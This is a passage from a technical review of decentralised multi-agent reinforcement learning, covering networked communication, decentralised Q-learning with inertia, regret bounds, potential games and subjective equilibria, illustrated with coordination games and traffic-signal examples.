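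where *k* runs over agent *i* and its neighbours. If three policies have scores of 3, 4 and 5 and the temperature τ is 1, their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. At a temperature of 10, they are 30%, 33% and 37%. Benjamin and Abate start with a low temperature, so that good policies spread quickly, and raise it over time. Near an equilibrium, a high score is more likely to reflect luck, and a higher temperature makes the agents less likely to copy it.

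### Networked, independent and centralised learners compared

The first experiments used 250 agents on an 8 × 8 grid. In one task, agents earned more for being on the same square as many others, without being told where to gather. In the other, they had to agree on one of four corners. Benjamin and Abate ran each test ten times, with only one exchange of messages per round. They tested broadcast ranges as short as a fifth of the grid's diagonal, or about two squares.

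In the gathering task, independent agents hardly learned. At every range except the shortest, networked agents matched the centralised learner and sometimes beat it. In the corner task, networked agents also earned much more than independent ones.

The results were less clear on a second measure, exploitability, which estimates how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium, even if the equilibrium is a poor one. In the A/B game, two controllers that always play B have zero exploitability but earn 6 instead of 10. In the corner task, networked agents with the shortest range ended with about the same exploitability as independent agents but a much higher return. The average return is therefore the more useful measure in games that reward agreement.

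In one test, every update had a 50% chance of failing, and the networked agents did better than both alternatives in the gathering task. When the central learner's update fails, the whole population stops improving for that round, whereas the chance that an agent and its seven neighbours all fail is 1 in 256. Another test began with 50 agents and added 200 partway through. Networked newcomers quickly picked up what the first 50 had learned, while independent newcomers started from nothing and set back the whole population.

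The follow-up study, *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), replaced the tables with neural networks and used 500 agents on grids of up to 100 × 100 squares. On the largest grid, networked agents earned significantly more reward than independent and centralised ones in both tasks, and their lead over the centralised learner was larger than before. They also earned more in a task that rewarded agents for spreading out, where copying a neighbour is less obviously useful.

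These agents could also use messages to estimate the mean field, which a single agent can't see. Each agent counts the others on the squares it can see, swaps counts with its neighbours and assumes that the remaining agents are evenly spread over the unseen squares. If the combined counts place 350 of 500 agents on 70 of 100 squares, the agent assumes 5 on each of the other 30. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents that exchanged counts just once did almost as well as when they received the true mean field. Only those with the shortest ranges did slightly worse, in one of the two tasks.

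*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) extended the approach to populations whose agents try to maximise the population's average reward. Each agent passes on a list of rewards, each labelled with the agent that earned it, and uses the list's average in place of the population's average. Networked agents again improved faster than independent and centralised ones, and in one class of game a shorter broadcast range helped.

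### Why the network can beat the centre

It seems odd that agents with partial information could learn faster than a central learner. In fact, the theory in the first study says that they can't do better than match it. This theory assumes that agents choose which policies to adopt without regard to quality, so communication helps only by making the population more uniform, which makes Q-values easier to estimate. If the network doesn't change and the agents always adopt the policy with the highest score, the remaining disadvantage compared with the central learner is roughly proportional to

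$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{d}\Big)^{C}$$

where *d* is the number of links between the two most distant agents and *C* is the number of exchanges per round. With *d* = 10, one exchange leaves 90% of the disadvantage and five leave 59%. After ten, every agent has the same policy and the disadvantage is gone.

But the proof of this guarantee requires settings that make learning impractically slow, so the version that Benjamin and Abate got to work used faster settings and a replay buffer, neither of which the proof covers. With the faster settings but no buffer, they saw no noticeable improvement even after 400 rounds.

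The networked agents win because they favour updates with high scores. Each of the 500 agents computes an update from its own data, and some updates are better than others. The centralised version gives everybody the update of one arbitrary agent. If three updates score 3, 4 and 5, an arbitrary choice scores 4 on average, while a choice using the probabilities above at a temperature of 1 averages about 4.6. Benjamin and Abate proved that networked agents improve faster in expectation if the scores rank the policies correctly and the whole population ends each round with a single policy. They call both assumptions strong. The first is doubtful in a task like gathering, where an agent may score well because it was already standing in a crowd.

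The result depends heavily on this definition of a centralised learner. The learner uses only one of the 500 agents' records and never compares candidate updates. A CTDE trainer would normally use every agent's data. A central server could also collect all 500 scores and send out the best policy, without waiting for it to spread from neighbour to neighbour. The experiments are good evidence for computing many updates in parallel and keeping the better ones, but they don't show that a network does this better than a well-designed central learner would. The networked agents also do 500 times as much learning computation as the centralised learner, and in the first study they used 100 steps for scoring for every 500 steps of data collection.

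### What the messages require

| Message | When agents send it | What the agents must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic parameters** | Every step | The same form of critic, and a view of the full state and all actions |
| **Selected experiences** | After each batch of experience | Observations, actions and the effects of those actions |
| **Policy and score** | Once per round | States, actions and rewards |
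| **Counts or rewards** | Every step | A common list of states or identities |

Bandwidth is rarely the main obstacle. On the 100 × 100 grid, each policy is a network of about 43,000 numbers, or roughly 170 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A cable between junctions could easily carry that. A small robot with a 250-kilobit-per-second radio link would need five to six seconds to send it, which is acceptable once per round but not at every step.

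Trust is a bigger problem, because agents report their own scores. Suppose a faulty agent sends a score of 10 to an agent whose other options have scores of 3, 4 and 5. At a temperature of 1, the receiver adopts the faulty policy with 99% probability, and if there is another exchange, it passes on the policy and the false score. Without a central controller, attackers have no single computer to target, and Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of this design. But an agent that kept sending the same false parameters would keep pulling its neighbours' critics towards them.

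Delays and lost messages matter too. The agents in the mean-field experiments finish their rounds together, so they need a common clock. The proof for averaged critics allows links to fail at random, but it assumes that agents use their neighbours' current parameters and that failures are unrelated to the rewards that follow. A storm that cuts radio links and slows the traffic would violate the second assumption.

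The need for similar agents limits the possible applications most. A policy for a four-way junction doesn't work at a three-way junction, and even two four-way junctions may have very different traffic. Agents that average their critics can have different policies and rewards, but each agent has to observe the whole system.

Agents with competing interests may also refuse to take part in the exchange. Benjamin and Abate reply that such agents would be no more willing to obey a central learner, and that communication raised returns even in the task that rewarded spreading out. But that test only compared populations where all agents communicated against ones where none did. It did not include an agent that listened without sending anything, which might do better still.

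Critics object to calling these methods decentralised, and they are right under the strict definitions used by Yongacoglu and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues. With enough sharing, the methods become hard to distinguish from central training. If every agent gives equal weight to everyone's critic, all the agents have the same critic, and Bolliger and colleagues accept that this amounts to central training. Agents that share every experience in effect have one common replay buffer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoid the argument by calling their approach "decentralized training with communication".

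The definition matters less to the owner of a fleet of identical warehouse robots than to the three companies that share a road. The fleet's owner can let the robots exchange anything, and benefits from a system that keeps learning when one robot or the link to head office fails. The companies would have to reveal their policies, data or actions to competitors. So far, the evidence that this approach would help the fleet's owner also comes from simulated grids and games, and Benjamin and Abate leave real-world tests to future work.

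## Whether separate learners settle down without a coordinator

Agents that all learn from one continuing stream of data can settle on an equilibrium, but existing proofs cover only certain algorithms in certain kinds of game. Yongacoglu and colleagues' paper on unsynchronised Q-learning cites a proof that ordinary independent Q-learning can fail to converge even in small games with a single state.

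In the A/B game, matching on A earns 10, matching on B earns 6 and a mismatch earns nothing. Suppose controller 1 plays A, controller 2 plays B, and each has learned exactly what its own actions would earn against the other's current choice. Controller 1's best reply is B, which would earn 6, and controller 2's best reply is A, which would earn 10. If both switch at once, they mismatch again and still earn nothing. If they keep switching at the same time, they will mismatch forever, even though each is responding correctly to what the other just did.

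The problem is solved if each controller tosses a coin before switching and stays put with probability one half. If both stay or both switch, they remain mismatched. If only controller 2 switches, they match on A, and if only controller 1 switches, they match on B. These four outcomes are equally likely, so the controllers have a 50% chance of matching in each round and need two rounds on average. After ten rounds, fewer than one pair in a thousand would still be mismatched. Once they match, neither can gain by switching alone, so they stay at 10 or 6, with equal chance of each.

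This tendency to stay put is called inertia. If both controllers stay with probability λ, the chance of matching in a round is

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

which is highest at one half. With λ = 0.9 it falls to 18%, and matching takes between five and six rounds on average. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 eventually works, and the two controllers can use different values. But their coin tosses must be independent. The shared random seeds that help agents coordinate their replay buffers would be a disaster here, because both controllers would always stay or switch together.

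### Decentralised Q-learning

Real controllers don't start out knowing what each action earns against their partners' policies. Arslan and Yüksel let them find out by dividing time into exploration phases, during which every agent keeps its policy fixed. The idea of holding policies fixed while agents test them comes from work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 2006 on games without states. Each agent does the following in every phase:

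1. It follows its current policy, except that with a small probability ρ it picks an action at random.
2. After each step, it makes an ordinary Q-learning update, with a learning rate that falls as it revisits the same state and action.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies that look close to optimal.
4. If its current policy is on the list, it keeps that policy. Otherwise, it still keeps the policy with probability λ, and with probability 1 − λ it picks a policy from the list at random.

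In terms of rewards rather than costs, a deterministic policy πᵢ is on agent *i*'s list if

$$Q_i(s,\pi_i(s)) \geq \max_{a} Q_i(s,a) - \delta \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where δ is a small tolerance for errors in the Q-values.

During a phase, the other agents follow fixed policies and explore at fixed rates, so each agent faces an ordinary MDP and its Q-values approach the correct ones. An agent needs to see the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but it doesn't need to know that other agents exist.

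The tolerance δ and the exploration rate ρ must both be below limits that depend on the game. In the A/B game, the difference between a controller's two actions is 10 when its partner plays A and 6 when its partner plays B. The tolerance must be below the smaller difference, or a controller might treat a bad action as good enough. Exploration distorts what the partner learns. If a controller explores on a fraction ρ of steps, half of its random choices are the action it would have played anyway, so the value of matching it on A falls from 10 to 10 − 5ρ. With δ = 3, the conditions in the proof allow any exploration rate below 30%. If the reward for matching on B were only 0.1, the limit would be 0.5%, even with the best choice of δ. The agents can't calculate these limits in advance because they don't know the game.

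### Games in which best replies lead somewhere

Inertia helps only if some sequence of switches leads to an equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel call a game weakly acyclic if agents can reach an equilibrium from every combination of deterministic policies by switching one at a time, each to a best reply that improves its own reward. Such a game may still contain cycles, because the definition requires only that one such sequence exists from each starting point.

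When one member of a team switches to a better reply, the shared long-run reward rises from at least one starting state and doesn't fall from any other, so the team can never return to an earlier combination of policies. If the team has finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many combinations, so the switches must eventually stop, and they can stop only where no member can improve alone.

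The same is true of potential games, where agents have their own rewards, but a single function, the potential, rises whenever one agent alone changes its action and gets a higher reward. A standard example is drivers choosing between roads that get slower as more people use them. Each driver cares only about their own journey, but if they switch one at a time, and only to faster roads, they never return to an earlier arrangement.

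Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic. One player wins a coin if the two players' choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would gain by switching, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium to reach.

Arslan and Yüksel proved three results for weakly acyclic games. If every phase is long enough, then after some number of phases the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases grow without limit, this probability approaches 1. If they grow fast enough, the agents settle permanently on one equilibrium with probability 1. The proof also assumes that some sequence of joint actions can take the system from any state to any other. It shows that suitable phase lengths exist, but not what they are. Growing phases would make a live system increasingly slow to react to changes such as roadworks.

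The proof compares the chance of reaching an equilibrium with the chance of leaving one. When the Q-values are accurate, agents at an equilibrium stay there. Elsewhere, there is always some chance that exactly the right agents switch in the right order while the others stay put. Let *p* be the smallest such chance over a fixed number of phases, and let *e* be the chance that an agent's Q-values are too inaccurate at some point during those phases. In the long run, the agents are at an equilibrium with a probability of at least roughly

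$$\frac{(1-e)\,p}{e + (1-e)\,p}$$

In the A/B game, *p* is one half for a single phase, so with a 1% error rate the formula guarantees about 98%. Suppose instead that ten agents all want to switch, but they would reach an equilibrium only if one particular agent switched alone. With inertia of one half, the chance that that agent switches while the other nine stay is 1 in 1,024. With the same 1% error rate, the formula guarantees only about 9%. Raising the guarantee to 98% would require an error rate of about 1 in 50,000, and therefore much longer phases.

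Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Both players see a two-state signal that correctly indicates 70% of the time whether both cooperated on the previous step. The game has two equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, they cooperate when the signal indicates that both cooperated and defect otherwise. The players explored on 10% of steps and had inertia of one half. The simulation ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting points.

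| Steps per phase | Policies at an equilibrium | Same policies as players with perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

The last column compares the learners with players who always knew their exact best replies. At 1,000 steps per phase, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium, but often a different one from the one those players reached. Errors in the learners' Q-values therefore often affected which equilibrium they reached but rarely prevented them from settling.

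A second algorithm in the same paper covers a larger class of games. Each agent estimates the value of its current policy and of one randomly chosen alternative, and considers switching if the alternative is better. The alternative doesn't have to be the best reply, so agents can escape cycles they would never leave if they switched only to best replies. However, each agent has to maintain two sets of Q-values and tests only one alternative per phase.

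### Phases that don't coincide

Both algorithms need all agents to start and end their phases together. Without a shared timetable, one agent may change its policy halfway through another's phase, and the second agent's Q-values then mix results from two different environments.

Suppose controller 1 runs a phase of 1,000 steps and tries A and B equally often. Controller 2 plays B for the first 900 steps and then switches to A. If controller 1 takes a simple average of its rewards, using a learning rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit, it values A at 1 and B at 5.4. It will then choose B, although controller 2 now plays A.

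Yongacoglu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the learning rate constant. With a rate of 0.08, each new result reduces the weight of all earlier results by 8%. After the last 100 steps, controller 1 has tried each action 50 times against its partner's new policy, and the older results have a combined weight of only about 1.5%. The controller's estimates are about 9.8 for A and about 0.1 for B, so it chooses correctly.

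When rewards are random, the estimates never stop fluctuating if the learning rate is constant. A smaller rate reduces the fluctuations, but old results then lose their influence more slowly. With a rate of 0.01, controller 1 would need about 415 tries of each action, rather than 50, to reduce the old results to the same weight.

Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, but the rest of the algorithm is almost unchanged. Phase lengths must lie between a minimum *T* and a maximum *RT*, where *R* is the same for all agents. Without the maximum, an agent's phases might be so long that its neighbours always change their policies partway through.

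The proof groups the moments when agents may change policy into active periods. With *N* agents, these periods are separated by at least *T*/*N* steps in which no agent changes policy and the agents can correct their Q-values. Within an active period, each agent has at most *R* + 1 chances to switch. Because of inertia, there is then a positive probability that only the right agent switches and all the others keep their policies at every opportunity.

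The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for common phases. In any weakly acyclic game, if the learning rates are small enough and the phases long enough, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. The theorem doesn't show that they eventually stop changing their policies. A run of misleading results may occasionally cause them to leave an equilibrium, and they then have to return to it or reach another.

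The agents also still need some coordination, because somebody has to choose *T* and *R* so that all their phases fall within the range. *T* must grow with the number of agents to keep the quiet gaps long enough. With a minimum phase of 5,000 steps, the guaranteed gap is 2,500 steps for two agents but only 50 for a hundred. Agents may choose their phase lengths at random, but the proof doesn't cover lengths that depend on what has happened so far, as when a traffic signal extends its phase after an unusual day.

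Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two players, two actions and two states, one with low penalties and one with high penalties. Choosing the same action always brings a smaller immediate penalty. But in the high-penalty state, players who match have only a 25% chance of moving to the low-penalty state, compared with 90% if they choose different actions. They should therefore match in the low-penalty state and differ in the high-penalty one. If both try to correct a mistake at once, they can keep changing their actions in response to each other, as in the A/B game.

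The test consisted of 500 trials with random starting policies. Each phase lasted a random number of steps between 5,000 and 15,000. The players explored on 5% of steps, used a learning rate of 0.08 and had inertia of 0.2.

| Step | Trials at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

After that, the share stayed above 98%. The players typically reached an equilibrium after a few policy changes, although the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching one over two active periods is only 0.2¹⁶ for this game, or about 7 in a trillion.

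But the game is tiny, since each player has only four Q-values to learn. If each step were a 90-second traffic-signal cycle, 40,000 steps would still take nearly six weeks. Larger systems would take much longer, because every agent has to learn a value for every state of the whole system. Ten junctions, each with ten possible queue lengths, have ten billion joint states, most of which would never occur during a phase.

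### Learning from local states

Etesami's October 2026 algorithm avoids joint states and fixed phases, but it applies only to systems where each agent controls its own local state and affects the other agents only through their rewards.

One of Etesami's examples is a group of households with solar panels and batteries. A household's state is the charge in its battery, and its action is how much electricity it uses. The next day's charge depends on the sunshine and the household's own consumption. The price of electricity depends on how much all the households buy, so each household's reward depends on what the others buy. The model requires the random changes in each household's state to be independent of those in the others, so it suits households that are far apart better than neighbours who get similar weather.

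This independence makes it possible to describe a policy by how an agent spends its time. An occupancy measure ρᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the long-run share of steps on which agent *i* is in local state *s* and takes action *a*. If one household spends 10% of its time using little electricity with a full battery, and another spends 20% of its time using a lot with an empty one, they do both at once on 2% of steps. The long-run average reward is therefore

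$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} \rho_i(s,a)\, g_i(s,a)$$

where *g*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the average reward for that state and action, given how the other agents spend their time. For fixed behaviour by the others, this is a simple weighted sum. The agent wants to spend more time where *g*ᵢ is high, but it can't divide its time freely, since it must leave each state as often as it enters it. A household can't always use a lot of electricity and always have a full battery.

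The possible divisions depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent has to estimate. It counts what happens after each state and action, and keeps a confidence set of all the transition probabilities consistent with those counts. For a state-action pair tried *n* times, the margin of error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. The agent recalculates the set only when a pair's count reaches a power of two, so each pair can trigger at most 20 recalculations in a million steps. This delay makes the margins at most about 41% wider than with constant updates.

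The wait between recalculations is needed for the proof. Each recalculation changes the divisions of time that the agent considers possible, which may force a sudden change in its policy. Between recalculations, the policy changes only slightly at each step, which makes it possible to compare the changing system with one in which all the policies are fixed. The recalculations are rare enough to account for separately.

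The agent also adjusts its policy after every step, using the single reward *r* that it has just received. It estimates the reward rate of the pair it visited as

$$\hat{R}_i(s,a) = \frac{r}{\hat{\rho}_i(s,a)}$$

and sets the estimate for every other pair to zero. If a household expects to spend 5% of its time in some pair and earns 0.6 there, the estimate is 12. This looks far too high, but the household makes this estimate on only about 5% of steps and records zero on the rest, so the average is 0.6. It then shifts its planned division of time slightly towards pairs with high estimates, while staying within the confidence set. Every pair keeps a small minimum share δ, so the agent never stops exploring.

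### What low regret guarantees

Etesami's main result concerns regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, with the other agents' policies left as they were. With high probability, every agent's average regret over *T* steps satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t) - V_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\big] \leq \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{C_2}{T}$$

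for every fixed policy πᵢ′ that respects the minimum shares. Apart from logarithmic factors, *C*₁ and *C*₂ don't depend on *T*. Once the first term dominates, halving the bound takes about four times as many steps.

The constants depend on the sizes of the local state spaces and on how quickly agents move around them. The result's greatest strength is that these constants grow only about linearly with the number of agents. Twenty households with five battery levels each have about 95 trillion joint states, but each household has to learn about only its own five.

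The constants can still be enormous. The theorem applies only when *T* is at least

$$\frac{256\,S^3 A\,H^4}{\delta^4}$$

where *S* and *A* are the largest numbers of local states and actions, and *H* is the longest average time that any fixed policy takes to visit every local state. Suppose each household has five battery levels and three actions, a minimum share of 0.05 and an *H* of 20 steps. The theorem then starts to apply after about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 78 million years at one step per second. The algorithm may work much sooner, but the paper contains proofs and proposed applications rather than experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how soon.

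Low regret also doesn't mean that the learners' policies settle down. When the two controllers always switch together and never match, controller 1's partner plays A half of the time, so always playing A would have earned controller 1 an average of 5 instead of 0. Its regret is 5, and an algorithm with vanishing regret can't behave like this forever. If the controllers instead matched on A one day and B the next, and kept alternating, they would average 8. Neither would have any regret, because always playing A would have earned 5 and always playing B 3.

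In general, when every agent has low regret, the history of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a mixture of joint policies from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. This is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium, but it is reasonable when rewards can take any form, because finding a Nash equilibrium is then computationally hard.

Etesami also considers games with a single equilibrium, where the agents' incentives, taken together, point towards that equilibrium from anywhere else. In these games, if the agents reduce the size of their policy changes at a suitable rate, their policies converge with high probability to an approximate equilibrium. The A/B game isn't one of these games, because matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria. This stronger result therefore excludes many of the games in which agents most need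 to coordinate.

### Nearly potential games

Batteries fit the independent-state model, but traffic doesn't. A month earlier, Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studied systems where any agent's action may affect the shared state. These systems instead need an approximate potential Ψ. Whenever agent *i* alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, the change in its own value has to be close to the change in Ψ:

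$$\Big|\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big] - \big[\Psi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Psi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\Big| \leq \alpha$$

If α is zero, the game is an exact potential game. A team is the simplest case, with the shared value as its potential.

Each agent observes the full state and its own actions and costs. After every step, it uses that step's cost to adjust its action probabilities in the state it just visited. Nothing resets the system, and different states are updated at different times.

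The guarantee is about the Nash gap, which is similar to exploitability and measures the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The gap is 10 when the two controllers mismatch on A and B, and 0 when they match. If the average gap is small, the agents spent most of their time near equilibria, which low regret alone doesn't show. They may still have moved from one equilibrium to another.

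This stronger result comes with slower learning. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the average gap falls as *T*^(−2/15) when the agents learn fully online. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting each batch of data, the bound falls as *T*^(−1/4).

| Guarantee | Rate | Extra steps needed to halve the bound | Extra steps needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regret with independent local states** | *T*^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
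| **Nash gap, policies fixed in batches** | *T*^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| **Nash gap, fully online** | *T*^(−2/15) | 181 times | 32 million times |

These rates are for upper bounds, so actual learning may be faster, and they describe only the part of the error that shrinks. The bound also includes fixed terms for α, for any lasting bias in the agents' estimates and for the greatest effect that one agent's action can have on the next state. A busy traffic signal can have a large effect on the queues around it, so the guaranteed gap might remain large however long the signals learn. In the general online case, the analysis also magnifies the effect of α, but a more specific potential structure, which applies state by state, avoids this.

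The method is most useful when each agent has a small effect on a large system. Etesami applies it to users who send computing jobs to shared machines. A machine slows down as more jobs arrive, and its condition changes over time. The users learn from their own delays where to send jobs, without a central scheduler. Earlier work on such games needed resets and had to compute equilibria centrally. One earlier decentralised method learned online in exact potential games, but its guarantee held only in the limit of infinite time and gave no rate.

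### Opponents with opposite interests

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Best replies with inertia can't settle in this game because one player always wants to switch. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, but the phase-based algorithms search only for deterministic policies.

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) builds on an older method called fictitious play. Each player assumes that its opponent chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from the opponent's past actions and plays a best reply. Although the assumption is wrong, because the opponent is learning too, the players' estimates converge to an equilibrium in every one-state game that is either two-player zero-sum or gives all players the same reward.

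One proof for zero-sum games uses the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. If the players adjust continuously, this sum falls to zero, where the players are by definition at an equilibrium. The argument then extends to players who adjust in small, separate steps.

Fictitious play also resolves the mismatch in the A/B game. After playing A against B and then B against A, each controller has seen its partner play A half the time. The expected payoff is now 5 for A and 3 for B, so both choose A. But the controllers don't always coordinate when their estimates converge. If matching on B also gave 10, the two actions would be tied, and with an unlucky tie-breaking rule the controllers would mismatch forever. They would earn nothing, even though their estimates would approach equal probabilities, an equilibrium with an average payoff of 5.

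Ozdaglar and colleagues review methods that extend this approach to zero-sum games with many states. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe these methods as adjusting policies quickly and estimates of long-run value slowly, so that the players face an almost unchanging game in each state. Ozdaglar and colleagues cover players who know the rules and see their opponent's actions, players who see the actions but don't know the rules, and players who do neither. Only the last case meets the conditions for online decentralised learning. In all three cases, the players converge without coordinating or knowing that their interests are opposed.

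### Which guarantee applies

The three companies that maintain signals along one road don't fit any of these classes well. They aren't a team, because each wants to clear its own stretch. They aren't pure opponents, because a jam can hurt all of them, and their local states aren't independent. An approximate potential may exist, but using it to predict performance would require knowing how large the fixed errors are. If a road authority published every queue length and paid all three companies according to the total delay, they would become a team that observes the full state, and the guarantees for decentralised Q-learning would apply.

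| Game class | Guarantee | What each agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams, exact potential games and other weakly acyclic games, with common phases** | Settles permanently on an equilibrium if phases grow fast enough | Full state, own actions and rewards, a shared timetable |
| **The same games, with separate phases** | At an equilibrium with high probability at any late time | Full state, own actions and rewards, phase lengths within a common range |
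| **Exact and nearly potential games, fully online** | Average Nash gap falls as *T*^(−2/15), down to a level set by fixed errors | Full state, own actions and rewards |
| **Two-player zero-sum games** | Convergence to an equilibrium | Full state, own actions and rewards |
| **Independent local states, any rewards** | Average regret falls as *T*^(−1/2) | Own local state, actions and rewards |
| **Independent local states, one stable equilibrium** | Policies converge to an approximate equilibrium with high probability | Own local state, actions and rewards |

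## What uncoordinated learners can and cannot reach

A proof that agents settle on an equilibrium doesn't show that the equilibrium is good. In the A/B game, decentralised Q-learning can leave both controllers playing B and earning 6, when they could earn 10 by both playing A.

### Reaching the team optimum

Under decentralised Q-learning, an agent deciding whether to keep its policy checks only whether that policy is close to the best reply to what the others are doing. In their paper on optimality in teams, Yongacoglu and colleagues introduced a newer algorithm in which the agent also checks whether it is doing as well as it did in the recent past.

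The agents still learn in common phases and hold their policies fixed until each phase ends. Agent *i* then adds up the Q-values of the actions that its policy chooses in each state. It compares this score with its best score from the last *W* phases:

$$S_k = \sum_s Q_i(s,\pi_i(s)), \qquad S_k \geq \max\{S_{k-1},\ldots,S_{k-W}\} - d$$

The small allowance *d* covers errors in the Q-values. An agent that passes this test can follow the old rule, but with a small probability η it picks one of its policies at random instead. An agent that fails picks a policy at random with a much higher probability κ.

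The test works because the team optimum gives every agent a higher score than any other joint policy. Once the agents have tried the optimum, each can recognise it from its own score. Each agent needs to observe the full state, its own actions and its own rewards, as in decentralised Q-learning. The method also works when rewards differ, provided there are joint policies that every agent prefers to all others.

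Suppose both controllers play B and count only immediate rewards, with η at 1% and κ at 100%. About once in 100 phases, one of them tries A alone. Both then earn nothing, fail the test and choose at random until they match again, with A and B equally likely. On average, they take about 200 phases to match on A. After that, both remember earning 10, so the 6 they would earn by matching on B no longer passes the test. Later experiments break up the match on A about once in 100 phases, but the controllers restore it in four phases on average. They therefore play A in about 96% of phases.

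Agents have to keep experimenting because their memory is limited. With unlimited memory, a single score that was too high by luck would set a standard that no policy could ever meet. But agents that forget old scores may also forget the optimum, and then they need random experiments to find it again. They therefore never settle on the optimum permanently, and the theorem guarantees it only with high probability at any late time.

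Engineers who know roughly what counts as a good result can replace the memory with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 8, the controllers would keep searching until they matched on A. If they also stopped experimenting while they met the threshold, and their phases grew long enough, they would eventually stay at A with probability 1. With a threshold of 5, they might stop at B.

### The price of random search

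Reducing η to 0.1% would keep the two controllers at A in about 99.6% of phases, but they would need about 2,000 phases to find it. If each phase lasts 5,000 steps and each step is a 90-second signal cycle, the search would take more than 28 years, compared with nearly three years when η is 1%.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a team of two agents with two states and two actions. Each agent has four deterministic policies, and only one of the 16 combinations is optimal. Three others are equilibria with worse results. In one version, agents that failed the test searched purely at random. In another, they mostly switched to best replies. The last column of the table gives a lower bound for purely random search, which the paper derives for agents whose scores contain no errors:

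$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \eta_i}{\sum_i \eta_i + \prod_i \kappa_i/m_i}$$

where *m*ᵢ is the number of policies agent *i* can choose from.

| η | Mostly best replies | Random search only | Lower bound for random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 64% | 43% | 38% |
| **1%** | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| **0.5%** | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| **0.1%** | 97% | 95% | 97% |

The measured shares are close to the bound, although the simulated agents had to estimate their scores from phases of 5,000 or 10,000 steps. They also remembered only 50 phases, whereas the proof requires a memory of more than 300 million when η is 0.1% and search is purely random.

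The product in the formula is the main obstacle in larger systems. With two actions and 20 states, each agent has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, so two agents have about a trillion combinations. If only one is optimal, random search would need about a trillion phases to find it. Best replies can shorten the search, but they can also lead the agents back to the poor equilibrium they were trying to leave.

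### Correct calculations about the wrong environment

Agents that see only part of the state may appear, by their own estimates, to be at an equilibrium when they are not. An independent learner treats its latest observation as if it were the whole state. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that, in mean-field games, such a learner's Q-values still converge while all agents' policies stay fixed. This holds for all four observation channels, as long as every agent keeps trying every action and the system keeps returning to every state.

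The values converge to the correct ones for a simpler environment, in which the hidden part of the state is redrawn from its long-run frequencies at each step. That environment can differ greatly from the real one. Suppose a driver chooses each morning between a main road, which gives a reward of 10 on a fast day and 0 on a slow one, and a side road, which always gives 6. The main road is fast on 70% of days, so the driver learns a value of 7 for it and takes it every day. But slow days tend to come in runs, and the day after a slow day is fast only 20% of the time. On those mornings, the main road's expected reward is only 2, so the driver would do better on the side road. A learner without memory can't discover this, however long it trains.

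The learned values also depend on the agent's own policy. For example, a traffic signal that can't observe the next junction will learn a higher value for a long green light if it usually gives short ones. The short greens keep the next junction fairly empty, so an occasional long green works well. If the signal usually gives long greens, the next junction is often full and another long green achieves little.

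The values are correct if the agent sees the full state. They are also correct if it sees its own local state and the number of agents in each local state, provided all the other agents follow the same policy. If their policies differ, the counts are not enough, because it matters which agent is in which state. Suppose one neighbour always stays where it is and another always moves to state 2. An agent that sees one neighbour in state 1 and one in state 2 can't tell whether the one in state 1 is about to move. If it sees the same counts at the next step, it can work out that neither will move. Its earlier observations therefore contain useful information that its latest one lacks.

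### Equilibria that agents believe in

Yongacoglu and colleagues use these learned values to define a subjective equilibrium. Let *W*ᵢ(*y*, *a*) be agent *i*'s learned Q-value for action *a* after observation *y*, and let *V*ᵢ(*y*) be its learned value for continuing with its current policy. A joint policy is a subjective ε-equilibrium if, for every agent,

$$V_i(y) \geq \max_a W_i(y,a) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every observation } y$$

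Each agent then believes that it could gain at most ε by changing its policy. It can check this from its own data, but not whether it is at a true equilibrium. The driver on the main road passes the check, since 7 is more than 6, but still loses an average of 4 each morning after a slow day. Subjective equilibria therefore help predict where independent learners will stop, but don't show that the outcome is good.

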